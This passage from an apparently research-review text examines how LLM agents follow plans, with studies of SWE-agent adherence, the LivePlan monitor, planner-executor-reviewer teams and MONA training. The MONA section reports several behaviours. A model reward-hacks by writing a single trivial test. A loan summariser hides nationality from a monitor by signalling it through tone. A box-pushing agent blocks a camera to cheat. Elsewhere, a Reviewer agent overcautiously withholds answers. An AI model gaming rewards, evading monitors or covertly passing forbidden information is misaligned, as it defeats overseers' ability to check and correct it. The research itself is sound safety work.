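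Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5 mini's result to the difficulty of the issues. On easy issues, where the bug report probably already identified the problem's location, the model often skipped reproduction and went straight to the patch. It followed the plan more closely on hard issues, which it was also more likely to fail. Saving effort on a simple task is good judgment, and a reviewer who treated every skipped step as a fault would discourage it.

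The positive association in the other models may also be misleading, because failure can cause low compliance. An agent that runs out of budget or breaks its tools partway through an attempt never reaches validation, which lowers its coverage score. The experiments that changed the plan are better evidence that plans affect success, although they can't show that following every step does.

A skipped step can also mean that the model has memorised the solution. Without a plan, GPT-5 mini fixed 34 issues that it had failed to fix with one (only 4 of them repeatably), Devstral-small fixed 28 (16 repeatably), DeepSeek-V3 fixed 23 (4) and DeepSeek-R1 fixed 11 (7). Liu and colleagues read the attempts and found a common pattern. The standard plan required a reproduction test, and the agent wrote an incorrect one, then kept writing patches that failed that test. Without a plan, the same model skipped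 the test and wrote the correct patch.

This could mean that "reproduce the bug" is a bad instruction for an agent that can't write good tests. Or the model may have seen the fix during training, and the plan interfered with its recall. The log of actions would look the same in both cases. An experiment like the one on the Reader's altered passages could distinguish these explanations by changing the code so that the published fix no longer works.

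SWE-bench Pro offers a partial check for memorisation, since its designers tried to limit overlap with training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average on this benchmark, and the DeepSeek models kept navigating and patching without reaching validation. But the comparison covers only 31 of the benchmark's 266 Python issues, which the researchers chose because at least one of the four models could fix them under the standard plan. These issues are also harder, so the drop in compliance doesn't show whether the agents had relied on memorised solutions for SWE-bench Verified.

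Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning gave the models fixed habits, that some models overfitted to benchmark problems, and that optimising for short-term reward caused DeepSeek-R1's broken commands. They didn't train any models, so they couldn't test these explanations. They also suggest that a growing record of error messages and file contents crowds out the plan, which they could test by repeating the plan.

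Revising a plan can help too. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), web agents wrote a plan, explored the site and then replanned. The share of steps that matched a human-written plan fell from 79.6% to 65.0% for plans in ordinary language, but the agents completed significantly more of their subgoals. The paper's interpretation is that agents write more workable plans after exploring the site.

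### Plans that the model wrote itself

A designer wrote SWE-agent's four phases, which are the same for every issue. Users of Claude Code or Deep Research instead approve a plan that the model wrote for their task. One might expect a model to follow its own plan more faithfully than a designer's.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, using three recent open models on household tasks, two sets of web tasks and SWE-bench Verified. The model wrote a plan, then chose one action at a time in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in its context. A rule-based checker counted the plan as kept if the agent took every checkable step in the declared order, with any number of extra actions in between.

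| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable when one missed step counts as a failure. If an agent carries out each step with a fixed probability $q$, it follows a plan of $n$ steps with probability $q^n$. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed 37% of the shorter plans, which implies that $q$ is about 0.8 and predicts about 23% for the longer ones. It followed 21%, so the extra steps alone could explain its decline. Gemma followed 50% of the shorter plans, which predicts 36% for the longer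 ones, but it followed only 5%. Either it lost track of longer plans, or the tasks that called for them were harder.

These percentages are rough, because even people disagree about whether an agent has followed a plan. Two annotators judged 100 ALFWorld attempts, and their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The checker's agreement was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other. A supervisor who wants to make agents follow their plans would first need a clearer definition of a completed step.

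Software can avoid part of this problem by running the plan itself, as Elicit's programs do. Oota and colleagues built executors that dispatch the steps in the declared order, so the agent can't skip ahead. But an executor can still run out of budget before it finishes the plan. On ALFWorld, the executor for fixed plans finished every step in 54% to 73% of tasks, and the executor for larger plans with nested subgoals did so in 30% to 41%.

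A third executor revised the remaining steps after each result and completed 100% of its plans, presumably measured against the latest version of each. A user who approved the first version might not recognise the plan the agent completed, which is why Magentic-UI requests approval again when its plan changes.

### Reminders and corrections

The simplest way to try to improve adherence is to repeat the plan. When Liu and colleagues put the standard plan back into SWE-agent's context every five steps, all four models fixed more issues, and the gain held when counting only repeatable fixes. They think the reminders kept agents from straying, for example into unrelated directories. But compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three models. The reminders must have helped those three in a way the compliance score doesn't measure, perhaps by keeping them focused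 on the bug.

The same research group then built a system that steps in only when something seems to be going wrong. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, describe this system, LivePlan, which runs alongside SWE-agent:

1. The agent proposes its next action.
2. Before the action runs, a monitor adds it to a record of the attempt and checks ten fixed rules, without using a language model.
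3. If the action breaks no rule, it runs.
4. If it breaks a rule, LivePlan adds advice to the agent's context. A stronger language model writes the advice, based on the issue and the recent steps, unless it has already done so within the last five steps. In that case the agent gets a standard message.
5. For serious problems, LivePlan also blocks the action, up to five times in a row.

Five of the rules cover serious problems: patching before finding the bug, finishing without a patch, submitting without validation, and getting stuck in a loop of reasoning or of actions. The other five cover possible inefficiencies, such as repeating an earlier action or spending more than seven consecutive steps in one phase. The researchers chose seven because the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps in successful attempts and 7.6 in unsuccessful ones. LivePlan lets these actions run because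 a hard bug may need a long search.

In one example, DeepSeek-V3 wrote an incomplete patch and then got stuck writing and running throwaway tests. Without LivePlan, it stopped at step 55 with the issue unfixed. With LivePlan, the monitor detected the long validation phase at step 22, and the adviser suggested returning to the code's main logic. The agent submitted a correct patch at step 33.

The table shows the percentage of issues fixed on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro. The researchers also tested SAGE, in which a stronger model reads a finished attempt and writes a new plan for a second try. They tested two reduced versions of LivePlan as well, one with only the standard messages and one with no monitor, in which an adviser stepped in every five steps.

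| Model doing the work | SWE-agent alone | SAGE | Standard messages only | Adviser every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 58.0 |

On SWE-bench Verified, LivePlan raised the same three models' scores by 11.2, 10.6 and 5.0 points. It added about $0.08 to the average cost of an attempt. On SWE-bench Pro issues where two runs of SWE-agent alone had the same outcome, the gains shrank to 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points.

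LivePlan also improved adherence. The share of finished attempts with a serious problem fell from 56% to 34% on SWE-bench Pro and from 40% to 14% on SWE-bench Verified. Coverage and order improved, partly because the software prevented agents from skipping phases. Fidelity sometimes fell because the adviser recommended useful tests that weren't in the plan.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better adherence on the number of bugs fixed. The standard messages direct an agent back to a sensible process without any information about the particular bug. On the repeatable issues, they raised the score by only 0.5 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8 for Gemini, and not at all for MiniMax. Most of LivePlan's gain therefore seems to have come from the specific advice of a stronger model. In at least one case, that advice identified all five parts of the correct fix, which was much of the agent's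 job.

SAGE shows what can happen when an agent follows a bad plan faithfully. In one case, the stronger model's new plan told the agent to write code in a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and finished without a patch, although it had fixed the same issue under the original plan. An agent that followed the plan less strictly might have noticed the mistake.

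LivePlan had the opposite problem, with agents failing to carry out good advice. On SWE-bench Pro, it turned 92 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures across the three models. Two of the researchers compared the failures with the correct patches and attributed nearly all of them to this problem. In the case where the adviser had identified all five parts of the fix, MiniMax-M2.5 made some of the changes, undid one it later decided was wrong, and submitted a partial patch.

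Liu and colleagues propose training agents to follow such advice by rewarding the steps as well as the result, but they haven't tried it. No published 2026 study seems to measure the same agent's plan adherence before and after reinforcement learning. The nearest case may be the small model in *Plan Before Search* that stopped following its own plans during a failed training run.

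## Does an approved structure make answers more accurate?

LivePlan fixed more bugs than SWE-agent alone, but it also made extra calls to a stronger model. Most comparisons between a structured system and a single agent have this problem, because dividing the work usually means calling models more often, and extra calls can raise accuracy without any plan.

Suppose a model solves a type of maths problem 60% of the time. If a checker rejects wrong answers and allows up to three independent attempts, the success rate rises to $1-0.4^3=0.936$. So when a team of three modules beats a single agent that gets one attempt, the extra attempts may explain the difference, and a fair test gives both systems the same amount of computation.

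### Counting the cost of a team

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) sets out how to count that budget. In a chain with $L$ handovers, each module spends $x$ tokens on its own work and each message is $m$ tokens long. The total cost is about

$$C=(L+1)\,x+2mL$$

Message tokens count twice because one module writes each message and another reads it. If a planner, an executor and a reviewer in a chain each use 1,000 tokens and pass on two messages of 300 tokens each, the chain uses 3,000 + 1,200 = 4,200 tokens. The right comparison is with the best single agent that can use 4,200 tokens.

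Researchers often match budgets more loosely. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes an earlier study that matched average reasoning tokens at about 4,800 per attempt. In that study, the single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the team with a central coordinator averaged 27.7.

On questions with several linked steps, like the Namibia question, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents matched or beat teams that had the same number of reasoning tokens. Its explanation draws on a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If a module writes a message $M$ using only the context $C$, the message can't contain more information about the answer $Y$ than the context did:

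$$I(Y;M)\le I(Y;C)$$

Passing on the name "Sam Nujoma" loses nothing the next step needs, but a summary of ten documents may leave out a detail it does need. The inequality limits the information available to a model, not how well the model uses it. For example, in experiments by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, withholding the original question from some calls kept a user's misleading suggestion from influencing them.

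Structure can also cost more and add little. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of planner, executor and critic running on a frozen 7-billion-parameter model had the highest average score. But its lead over a single agent could have been due to chance, and the team cost 1.8 times as much. The planner and critic together added only 0.015 to the score. The paper limits this conclusion to small frozen models and notes that a bigger budget for improving the planner's and critic's instructions might change the result.

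### A team with and without its roles

Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, changed only the agents' roles and kept the number of agents, the order of work and the budget fixed. One model plays a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, which work in that order for up to six cycles. If the Reviewer approves the current answer, the system submits it to an evaluator that knows the correct answer. The evaluator either accepts it, which ends the run, or rejects it and gives a hint. If the Reviewer doesn't approve, the team starts another cycle without outside feedback. If the team never submits an answer, the evaluator grades it once, at the end.

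The researchers compared three versions:

- *With roles.* Each agent has its own instructions. For example, the Planner must not state a final answer.
- *Without roles.* All three agents receive the same general instruction to continue the work and give their current best answer. The third agent still decides whether to submit.
- *With enforced roles.* The software accepts only messages in a fixed format. The Planner's format has no field for an answer, and the Reviewer can only accept or criticise the Executor's answer.

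Gemma-4 (31 billion parameters) and gpt-oss (120 billion) were tested on 1,600 competition maths problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, and Llama-3.3 (70 billion) on 400 of them. The first two were also tested on 574 college science problems, but not with the enforced version.

On the maths problems, the role instructions made the agents specialise. All three agents stated their own final answer in at most 12% of first cycles with roles, compared with at least 85% without them. Nearly all of the difference came from the Planner, so the division of labour depended mostly on the rule against stating an answer. Part of the effect comes from the general prompt, which explicitly asks every agent for an answer.

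Specialising didn't make the first submitted answer more accurate. Gemma-4's first answer was right 80.2% of the time with or without roles, and Llama-3.3's was right about 31% of the time either way. Gpt-oss's was right 5 percentage points more often without roles. Yang and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss may gain from several independent solutions to the same problem, but they didn't test this.

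The versions differed much more after a wrong first answer. For gemma-4 on the maths problems, the team with roles still ended with a correct answer in 22% of such runs, and the team without roles did so in 61%. This difference raised final accuracy from 84.6% with roles to 92.1% without them. The team without roles also corrected wrong first answers more often in the other four combinations of model and benchmark.

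### The Reviewer who wouldn't submit

The most likely reason is that the Reviewer withheld answers. In gemma-4's runs with a wrong first answer, the team with roles submitted 1.27 answers on average, while the team without roles submitted 3.20. The team with roles never submitted anything in 84 of 316 such runs with gemma-4, and in 205 of 276 runs with Llama-3.3.

The Reviewer is told not to approve an answer in the cycle right after a rejection, but that rule explains only 19% of gemma-4's refusals. In later cycles where it was free to approve, it still refused 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues think an agent instructed to criticise will look for flaws.

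To test this explanation, the researchers kept the role instructions but had the software submit the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. They ran this test once, with gemma-4 on 400 maths problems.

| Version | First answer correct | Recovery | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With roles, Reviewer decides | 77.3% | 19.8% | 81.8% |
| With roles, every answer submitted | 76.8% | 61.3% | 91.0% |
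| Without roles | 79.5% | 54.9% | 90.8% |

Forcing submission removed the disadvantage of having roles. This is good evidence that the Reviewer's power to withhold answers was harmful in this system, although it comes from one exploratory run with one model.

Yang and colleagues also compared the two teams after the same number of verdicts and found almost no difference in recovery, 0.9 percentage points in favour of roles. But this comparison is weak because it counted a problem as a tie whenever the team with roles received only one verdict, which left no chance to recover from a failure. That happened in 141 of gemma-4's 236 pairs of maths runs.

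The evaluator's access to the correct answer limits how far these results apply. Teams could submit answers without penalty and get a reliable mark each time, as with the checker in the example at the start of this section. The run also stopped at the first correct answer, so a team could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Few real users have an evaluator that knows the answer. If checks were expensive or often wrong, a strict Reviewer could be worth having.

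Deleting roles to test whether they help can easily remove the evaluator's feedback by accident, because the feedback often reaches an agent through a slot in its role prompt. In a fourth version of the experiment, the researchers removed both the roles and the feedback. Gemma-4's recovery fell to 5%, which would have made the roles look very useful.

### Enforcing roles by message format

Under enforcement, the Planner never stated a final answer, as intended. But a model that judged a sample of first cycles still found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of them. Even when a format prevents the Planner from writing an answer, the Planner can still do the calculation.

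With the enforced format, the Reviewers approved answers more often and recovery rose, though the increase was statistically clear only for Llama-3.3. The format also caused a new kind of failure. The software rejected any message that broke the format and made the agent try again, and if the agent ran out of retries, the run ended without a result.

| Model | Runs that never finished | Recovery with role prompts | Recovery with enforced roles | Change in final accuracy | Change if unfinished runs are left out |
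|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4 | 8.0% | 22.2% | 31.4% | −2.3 points | +1.9 points |
| gpt-oss | 9.9% | 32.4% | 39.5% | −0.5 points | +3.6 points |
| Llama-3.3 | 17.0% | 1.4% | 13.9% | +1.8 points | +4.5 points |

The only statistically significant change in final accuracy was a drop for gemma-4. All three models show significant gains if unfinished runs are excluded, but Yang and colleagues had decided before collecting the data to count those runs as wrong, which is what a user would experience.

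Some of the failures may have come from lost information, because the enforced Executor received the plan but not the team's shared history. When the researchers restored the history on 400 problems, gemma-4's accuracy rose by 4.5 points, mainly because more runs finished, but gpt-oss's accuracy did not reliably change.

### Against one agent

Yang and colleagues also compared their teams with a single agent that had the same limit on model calls. The table shows final accuracy on the 1,600 maths problems.

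| Model | Single agent | Team with roles | Team without roles or feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4 | 86.9% | 84.6% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss | 79.0% | 80.3% | 81.9% |

For gemma-4, one agent was significantly better than either team. For gpt-oss, the team without roles was significantly better than one agent, but the team with roles was not. Although the cap was the same, the gemma-4 team with roles made 6.8 calls per problem, about twice the single agent's 3.2, and still did worse.

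The gemma-4 team that had no roles but received feedback is not in the table. It reached 92.1%, well above the single agent's score, but that score came from an earlier set of runs, and nobody has compared the two under identical conditions.

### A strong manager and a cheap worker

The same model filled all three roles in the team of planner, executor and reviewer, so the Planner was no more capable than the Executor. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) paired a strong model with a cheap one. The manager, Claude Sonnet 4.6, can't open the code. It reads a bug report, requests two or three investigations, writes a plan from the findings and reviews the patch. The worker, GPT-5-mini, explores the code and edits it.

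The table gives results on 200 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software bugs. Liu estimated the token counts from typical sessions and did not measure them.

| System | Issues fixed | Strong-model tokens | Cheap-model tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager directs the worker | 62% | 6,600 | 60,000 |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 60% | 30,000 | 0 |
| Manager only reviews the worker's patches | 53% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
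| GPT-5-mini alone | 51% | 0 | 15,000 |

The manager raised the cheap model's score by 11 points, while review alone raised it by 2. The full system did about as well as the strong model working alone, scoring 62% to its 60%, a difference of four issues out of 200. Even that lead may come from tuning. Liu used 50 issues to choose how strictly the worker should follow the plan, and the system led 32 to 29 on those. The 50 appear to be among the 200, and if they are, the system led 92 to 91 on the other 150.

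The worker also used about four times as many tokens as it did alone. Extra tokens probably don't explain the whole gain, because a pipeline with GPT-5-mini as both manager and worker used about 75,000 tokens and fixed 21 of 50 issues, compared with 22 for GPT-5-mini alone. The weak manager wrote plausible but wrong plans, and the worker carried them out. SWE-agent similarly did worse in some cases with a poor plan than with none.

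The system did better when the manager could not see the code. In early trials on five issues, a manager with access to the files tended to declare that someone had already fixed the bug, and the system fixed at most one issue. With text-only managers, it fixed two or three. Five issues are too few to prove much, but the result resembles the earlier cases in which a planner with access to the evidence did the executor's job.

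### Which tasks suit several agents?

*MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) studied this question with a trained orchestrator that writes the whole arrangement of subagents in one step, before any of them starts, and never receives their intermediate results. The subagents stay frozen, and GRPO trains the orchestrator on the usual score of 1 or 0 for the final answer. On some tasks, a score of 1 also requires correct intermediate answers.

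Their benchmark, MASBench, builds artificial problems in which the researchers control five properties:

- *Depth* is the length of the longest chain of subtasks that depend on one another.
- *Horizon* is the number of intermediate answers the system has to carry forward.
- *Breadth* is the largest number of results that any one subtask needs.
- *Parallel* is the number of independent groups of subtasks.
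- *Robustness* is the number of subtasks that come with a planted wrong answer.

With a weak subagent (a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters), the orchestrated systems generally beat a single agent, except on depth. A single line of reasoning suits a chain of steps, such as the two-step Namibia question. With a stronger subagent (gpt-oss), the advantage on the first four properties shrank or disappeared. Ke and colleagues conclude that several agents help most when the task is at the edge of what one agent can do.

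With the stronger subagent, only the robustness advantage remained. The single agent often accepted the planted answer, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. In one example, the orchestrator added a final agent and warned it about misleading notes.

These comparisons give the teams an advantage. Ke and colleagues trained the orchestrator on the same type of problem but did not train the single agent. The orchestrator could also call any number of subagents. In the robustness comparison, the orchestrator could have learned during training that the notes were wrong, so a single agent with similar training might do much better.

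Models trained for step-by-step reasoning also did worse as orchestrators than ordinary instruction-following models. They tended to solve the problem first and then pass it to one simple subagent, even when the subagent was more capable. Training made these one-agent systems more common, much like serial collapse in Kimi K2.5.

On five public benchmarks, MAS-Orchestra scored between 1.1 and 4.2 points higher than the best of the ready-made agents it could choose from. On the three maths and science benchmarks, Ke and colleagues allowed it at most one subagent, and it learned to hand over the entire task every time, so the gain there came from choosing and configuring a good subagent, not from splitting the problem. On BrowseComp+, a set of hard search questions, it learned to run three or four searches in parallel and combine the findings, which raised accuracy from 8.6% to 11.0%.

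### Training one agent instead

Developers can also focus on training a single agent. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports that one 14-billion-parameter model, trained only on whether it completed whole tasks, reached the top of the AppWorld leaderboard in February 2026. AppWorld tests agents on everyday jobs that can take dozens of steps across simulated apps. The agent has no separate planner, skill library or subagents.

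Many researchers had concluded that a single score at the end was too little information for such long tasks. *Explore More, Drift Less* blames the small number of attempts. GRPO needs a mix of successes and failures, and if each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of getting one is

$$P=1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

For a hard task that the model solves on 5% of attempts ($p = 0.05$), the chance of at least one success is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. The method, CANOPY, therefore uses 32 attempts per task. It also penalises drift from the original model and updates the weights only once on each batch of attempts.

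Training raised success on the normal test tasks from 22.8% to 79.5%, averaged over four runs. Cutting the group to eight attempts lowered the result by 16.4 points, removing the drift penalty lowered it by 7.0, and giving partial credit for passing some of the tests, much like Planner-R1's detailed reward, lowered it by 1.8. *Explore More, Drift Less* trained each variant only once, so the small differences may be noise. More attempts can't help a model that never succeeds, because $P$ is zero when $p$ is zero.

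The result shows that a high score doesn't require an approved structure, but structure may still help. Two systems scored higher than the trained agent by adding curated skills and other machinery to a much larger closed model, which scored about the same as the trained agent when used as a plain agent. One of the two also ran under more generous test rules. The experiment didn't test the trained model with a planner. The method also needs tasks that a program can check, and Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback for such tasks anyway.

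### How often to plan

Even a single agent that plans for itself can plan too much. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B write plans at different fixed intervals, from every step to not at all, in a graph-searching puzzle and in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In both the puzzle and the game, the agent performed best when it planned at an intermediate frequency. Planning before every action used the most tokens and, in the puzzle, led to the most backtracking, which suggests that the agent kept changing its plan.

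Paglieri and colleagues describe the choice as a comparison of benefit and cost. The benefit of replanning is the expected improvement in future reward:

$$A_{\text{plan}}=\mathbb{E}\big[V(c,p_{\text{new}})-V(c,p_{\text{old}})\big]$$

Here $c$ is the agent's current context, $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the plans, and $V$ is the reward the agent can expect from that point on. An agent should replan only when the gain in $V$ outweighs the extra tokens, the delay and the instability from frequent changes of direction. It has little to gain from replanning if it wrote a good plan two steps ago.

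They then trained a smaller Llama model to decide for itself when to plan, subtracting a penalty for each plan's tokens from the reward. When training started with reinforcement learning, the version that could plan did worse than the version that couldn't. When the model first learned to imitate 1,024 games played by the larger model, the version that could plan did better.

### When structure helped, and other reasons to want it

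Structure raised accuracy most convincingly where the modules differed in what they could do or what they received. Liu's manager was a stronger model than its worker. MAS-Orchestra's searchers each covered different material, and its subagents helped most on problems slightly too hard for a single subagent. Structure added little when one capable model filled every role or when each step depended on the one before. Almost none of these gains were measured under strictly equal budgets, so they may overstate the effect of the structure itself.

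A designer may still want a structure that leaves accuracy unchanged, for example because it can save time. Saving time was the clearest benefit of Kimi K2.5's swarm, but it requires subtasks that don't wait for one another.

Another reason is price. By Liu's estimates, the manager and worker together used more than twice as many tokens as the strong model alone, but most of them were cheap. If a strong-model token costs $c$ times as much as a cheap one, the pair is less expensive when

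$$6.6\,c+60<30\,c$$

so when $c$ is above about 2.6. A bigger price gap makes the arrangement attractive even if it fixes no more bugs.

The third reason is that people can read and change a plan before the work starts. Paglieri and colleagues had a person write plans for the trained agent in Crafter, and it then collected diamonds, which it never did on its own. An agent trained only to imitate the larger model followed such plans less reliably, so training on results made the agent easier to direct.

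Keeping the plan separate from the answer can also have little effect on accuracy. When Yang and colleagues told gemma-4's Planner not to solve the problem, it almost always complied, and the system's first answers were no worse. With gpt-oss, accuracy was 5 points lower when the roles were used. Training measures that keep modules in their roles may reduce accuracy further.

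## Can the structure be held in place while results are rewarded?

Gemma-4's Planner kept to its role on instructions alone, but Yang and colleagues never trained it. Training a planner on correct answers rewards it for putting the answer in its plan, so developers need to offset that incentive. They can withhold the final score from the planner, penalise it for drifting from its role, or reward good plans as well as good results.

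### Keeping later rewards away from earlier steps

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step $i$ gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow:

$$\text{credit}_i=r_i+\gamma\,r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots$$

where $\gamma$ is at most 1 and can make distant rewards count for less. *MONA*, which is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces this with

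$$\text{credit}_i=r^{I}_i+r^{A}_i$$

Here $r^{I}_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}_i$ is the overseer's approval, as in the opening section.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the method on a coding task with two steps, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model:

1. The model reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for it. A fixed copy of the model scores the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover.
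2. The model writes the program. Its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for length.

Suppose the problem is to sort a list of numbers. Correct tests earn at most 0.2, so the model can gain more by making the tests easy to pass. The table compares two sets of correct tests and leaves out the length penalty. The 0.7 is an invented figure.

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
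|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied lists | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| One sorted list, ten times | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model wrote the same test ten times. The test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the model's program returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more reward but produced programs that did worse on the researchers' own tests.

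Both methods used the same scores for the tests, so scoring the first step was not enough to protect it while the second step's reward also flowed back to it.

The researchers' loan experiment more closely resembles a planner and an executor. The model first summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's finances indicated the correct decision 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A separate monitor model penalised any summary that referred to nationality.

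The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties. It had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but wrote that an English applicant with identical finances had "very little disposable income". When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and switching nationalities made no difference.

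The summary writer's trick resembles the Decomposer's. Each passes the next module something that its instructions forbid, and the final score rewards it.

Under MONA, the second step, the decision, still learned a good deal from its own results. When a frozen, untrained model made the decisions from the MONA model's summaries instead, it earned only about half as much reward.

The researchers designed these environments to elicit the problem, so the results don't show how common it is. In a fourth environment, where two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, ordinary training didn't produce the collusion they expected. The agents tried several ways of sharing their limits and then went back to normal bidding.

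### Approval that depends on results

Predicting whether a step will help is hard, so a developer might instead have a frozen model finish the task and base the approval on the result. In the loan-summary experiment, a model trained this way again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the frozen decision maker responded to tone. Freezing the executor, as Moonshot did with K2.5's subagents, therefore doesn't by itself stop a planner from passing it forbidden information. EAGLET and TraceLift also reward their planners according to how well frozen executors do.

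A better forecaster can cause the same problem. The researchers imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will turn out. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was good.

One recommendation is for the overseer to judge how useful an action looks without seeing what happens afterward. A stricter option is to approve only actions that would help the overseer finish the task themselves, but this rules out more good plans.

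### When the overseer can't foresee a good plan

If the approval is accurate, MONA can improve on the overseer. Suppose the approval equals the reward that an expert would go on to earn from the next situation, $s'$. Then MONA chooses

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s)=\arg\max_a\big(r^{I}(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{expert}}(s')]\big)$$

where $V_{\text{expert}}$ is that expected reward. In each situation, this picks the best next action on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards. A standard theorem guarantees that a system that does this everywhere earns at least as much as the expert. If the expert is already optimal, so is MONA.

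The researchers give Move 37, from the program AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, as their example of a good plan that an overseer would miss. Top players first thought the move was a mistake and later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer who judged it in advance would probably have discouraged it.

Poor foresight can also make a system worse at ordinary work. In a small simulated world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and it could cheat by blocking a camera with another box. When trained using MONA with accurate approval, the agent learned to do the job properly. Random errors in the approval made it less reliable. Letting it count rewards from a few later steps restored its performance, but counting too many brought back the cheating. In early 2025, the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, partly because of this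 loss of performance.

Planners are also difficult to oversee because planting an answer in a subquestion really does help the executor. An honest overseer asked which subquestion will help a weak executor more should choose "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" over "Who succeeded #1?" The overseer must therefore also judge whether the planner is doing the executor's job. MONA removes the reward for exploiting a later step, but it can't correct an overseer who approves the wrong thing in the current step.

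### Anchoring the role

Role Anchor, the penalty that Cao and colleagues used on the Decomposer and the Reader, leaves the final score in place and adds a counterweight. It compares a module's predictions for the next token under two prompts. The role prompt, $s_r$, states the module's job, and the neutral prompt, $s_0$, leaves out the part of the instructions that defines the role. For a candidate token $v$ after the text $h$, the effect of the role is

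$$u(h,v)=\log p(v\mid h,s_r)-\log p(v\mid h,s_0)$$

This is positive if the role prompt makes the token more likely. Adding the same number to every token's value changes nothing, since probabilities always rescale to sum to 1. Cao and colleagues therefore subtract the average over the model's five most likely tokens, which gives the centred value $\bar u$. The loss compares $\bar u$ with its value in a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

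$$\mathcal L_{\text{role}}=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{1}{|\mathcal C_t|}\sum_{v\in\mathcal C_t}\big(\bar u_{\theta}(v)-\bar u_{\text{ref}}(v)\big)^2\right]$$

where $\mathcal C_t$ is the set of likely tokens at position $t$. Training then maximises the expected score minus $\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{role}}$, summed over the modules, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the Decomposer has written "Who succeeded" and has three likely continuations, each treated as one token. The probabilities are invented.

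| Next token | Neutral prompt | Role prompt | Effect of the role, $u$ | Centred effect, $\bar u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| Sam | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 | −1.52 |
| him | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.27 |

If training made the Decomposer ignore its role prompt, the two columns of probabilities would become identical, every effect would be zero, and the loss at this position would be $(1.25^2+1.52^2+0.27^2)/3\approx1.32$. The Decomposer would lose some of the reward for planting the answer with every plan it wrote this way.

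The penalty holds the role prompt's effect steady, but the model's wording can still change. Suppose training moved the neutral predictions to 0.01 for "#1", 0.98 for "Sam" and 0.01 for "him", while the role prompt multiplied them by the same factors as before. After rescaling, the Decomposer would write "Sam" 82% of the time under its role prompt, and the loss would be zero. Cao and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage, because the module's default behaviour can improve without a penalty. In their runs the Decomposer didn't change in this way, and planting stayed at 14%, but longer training or a stronger incentive might cause such a change.

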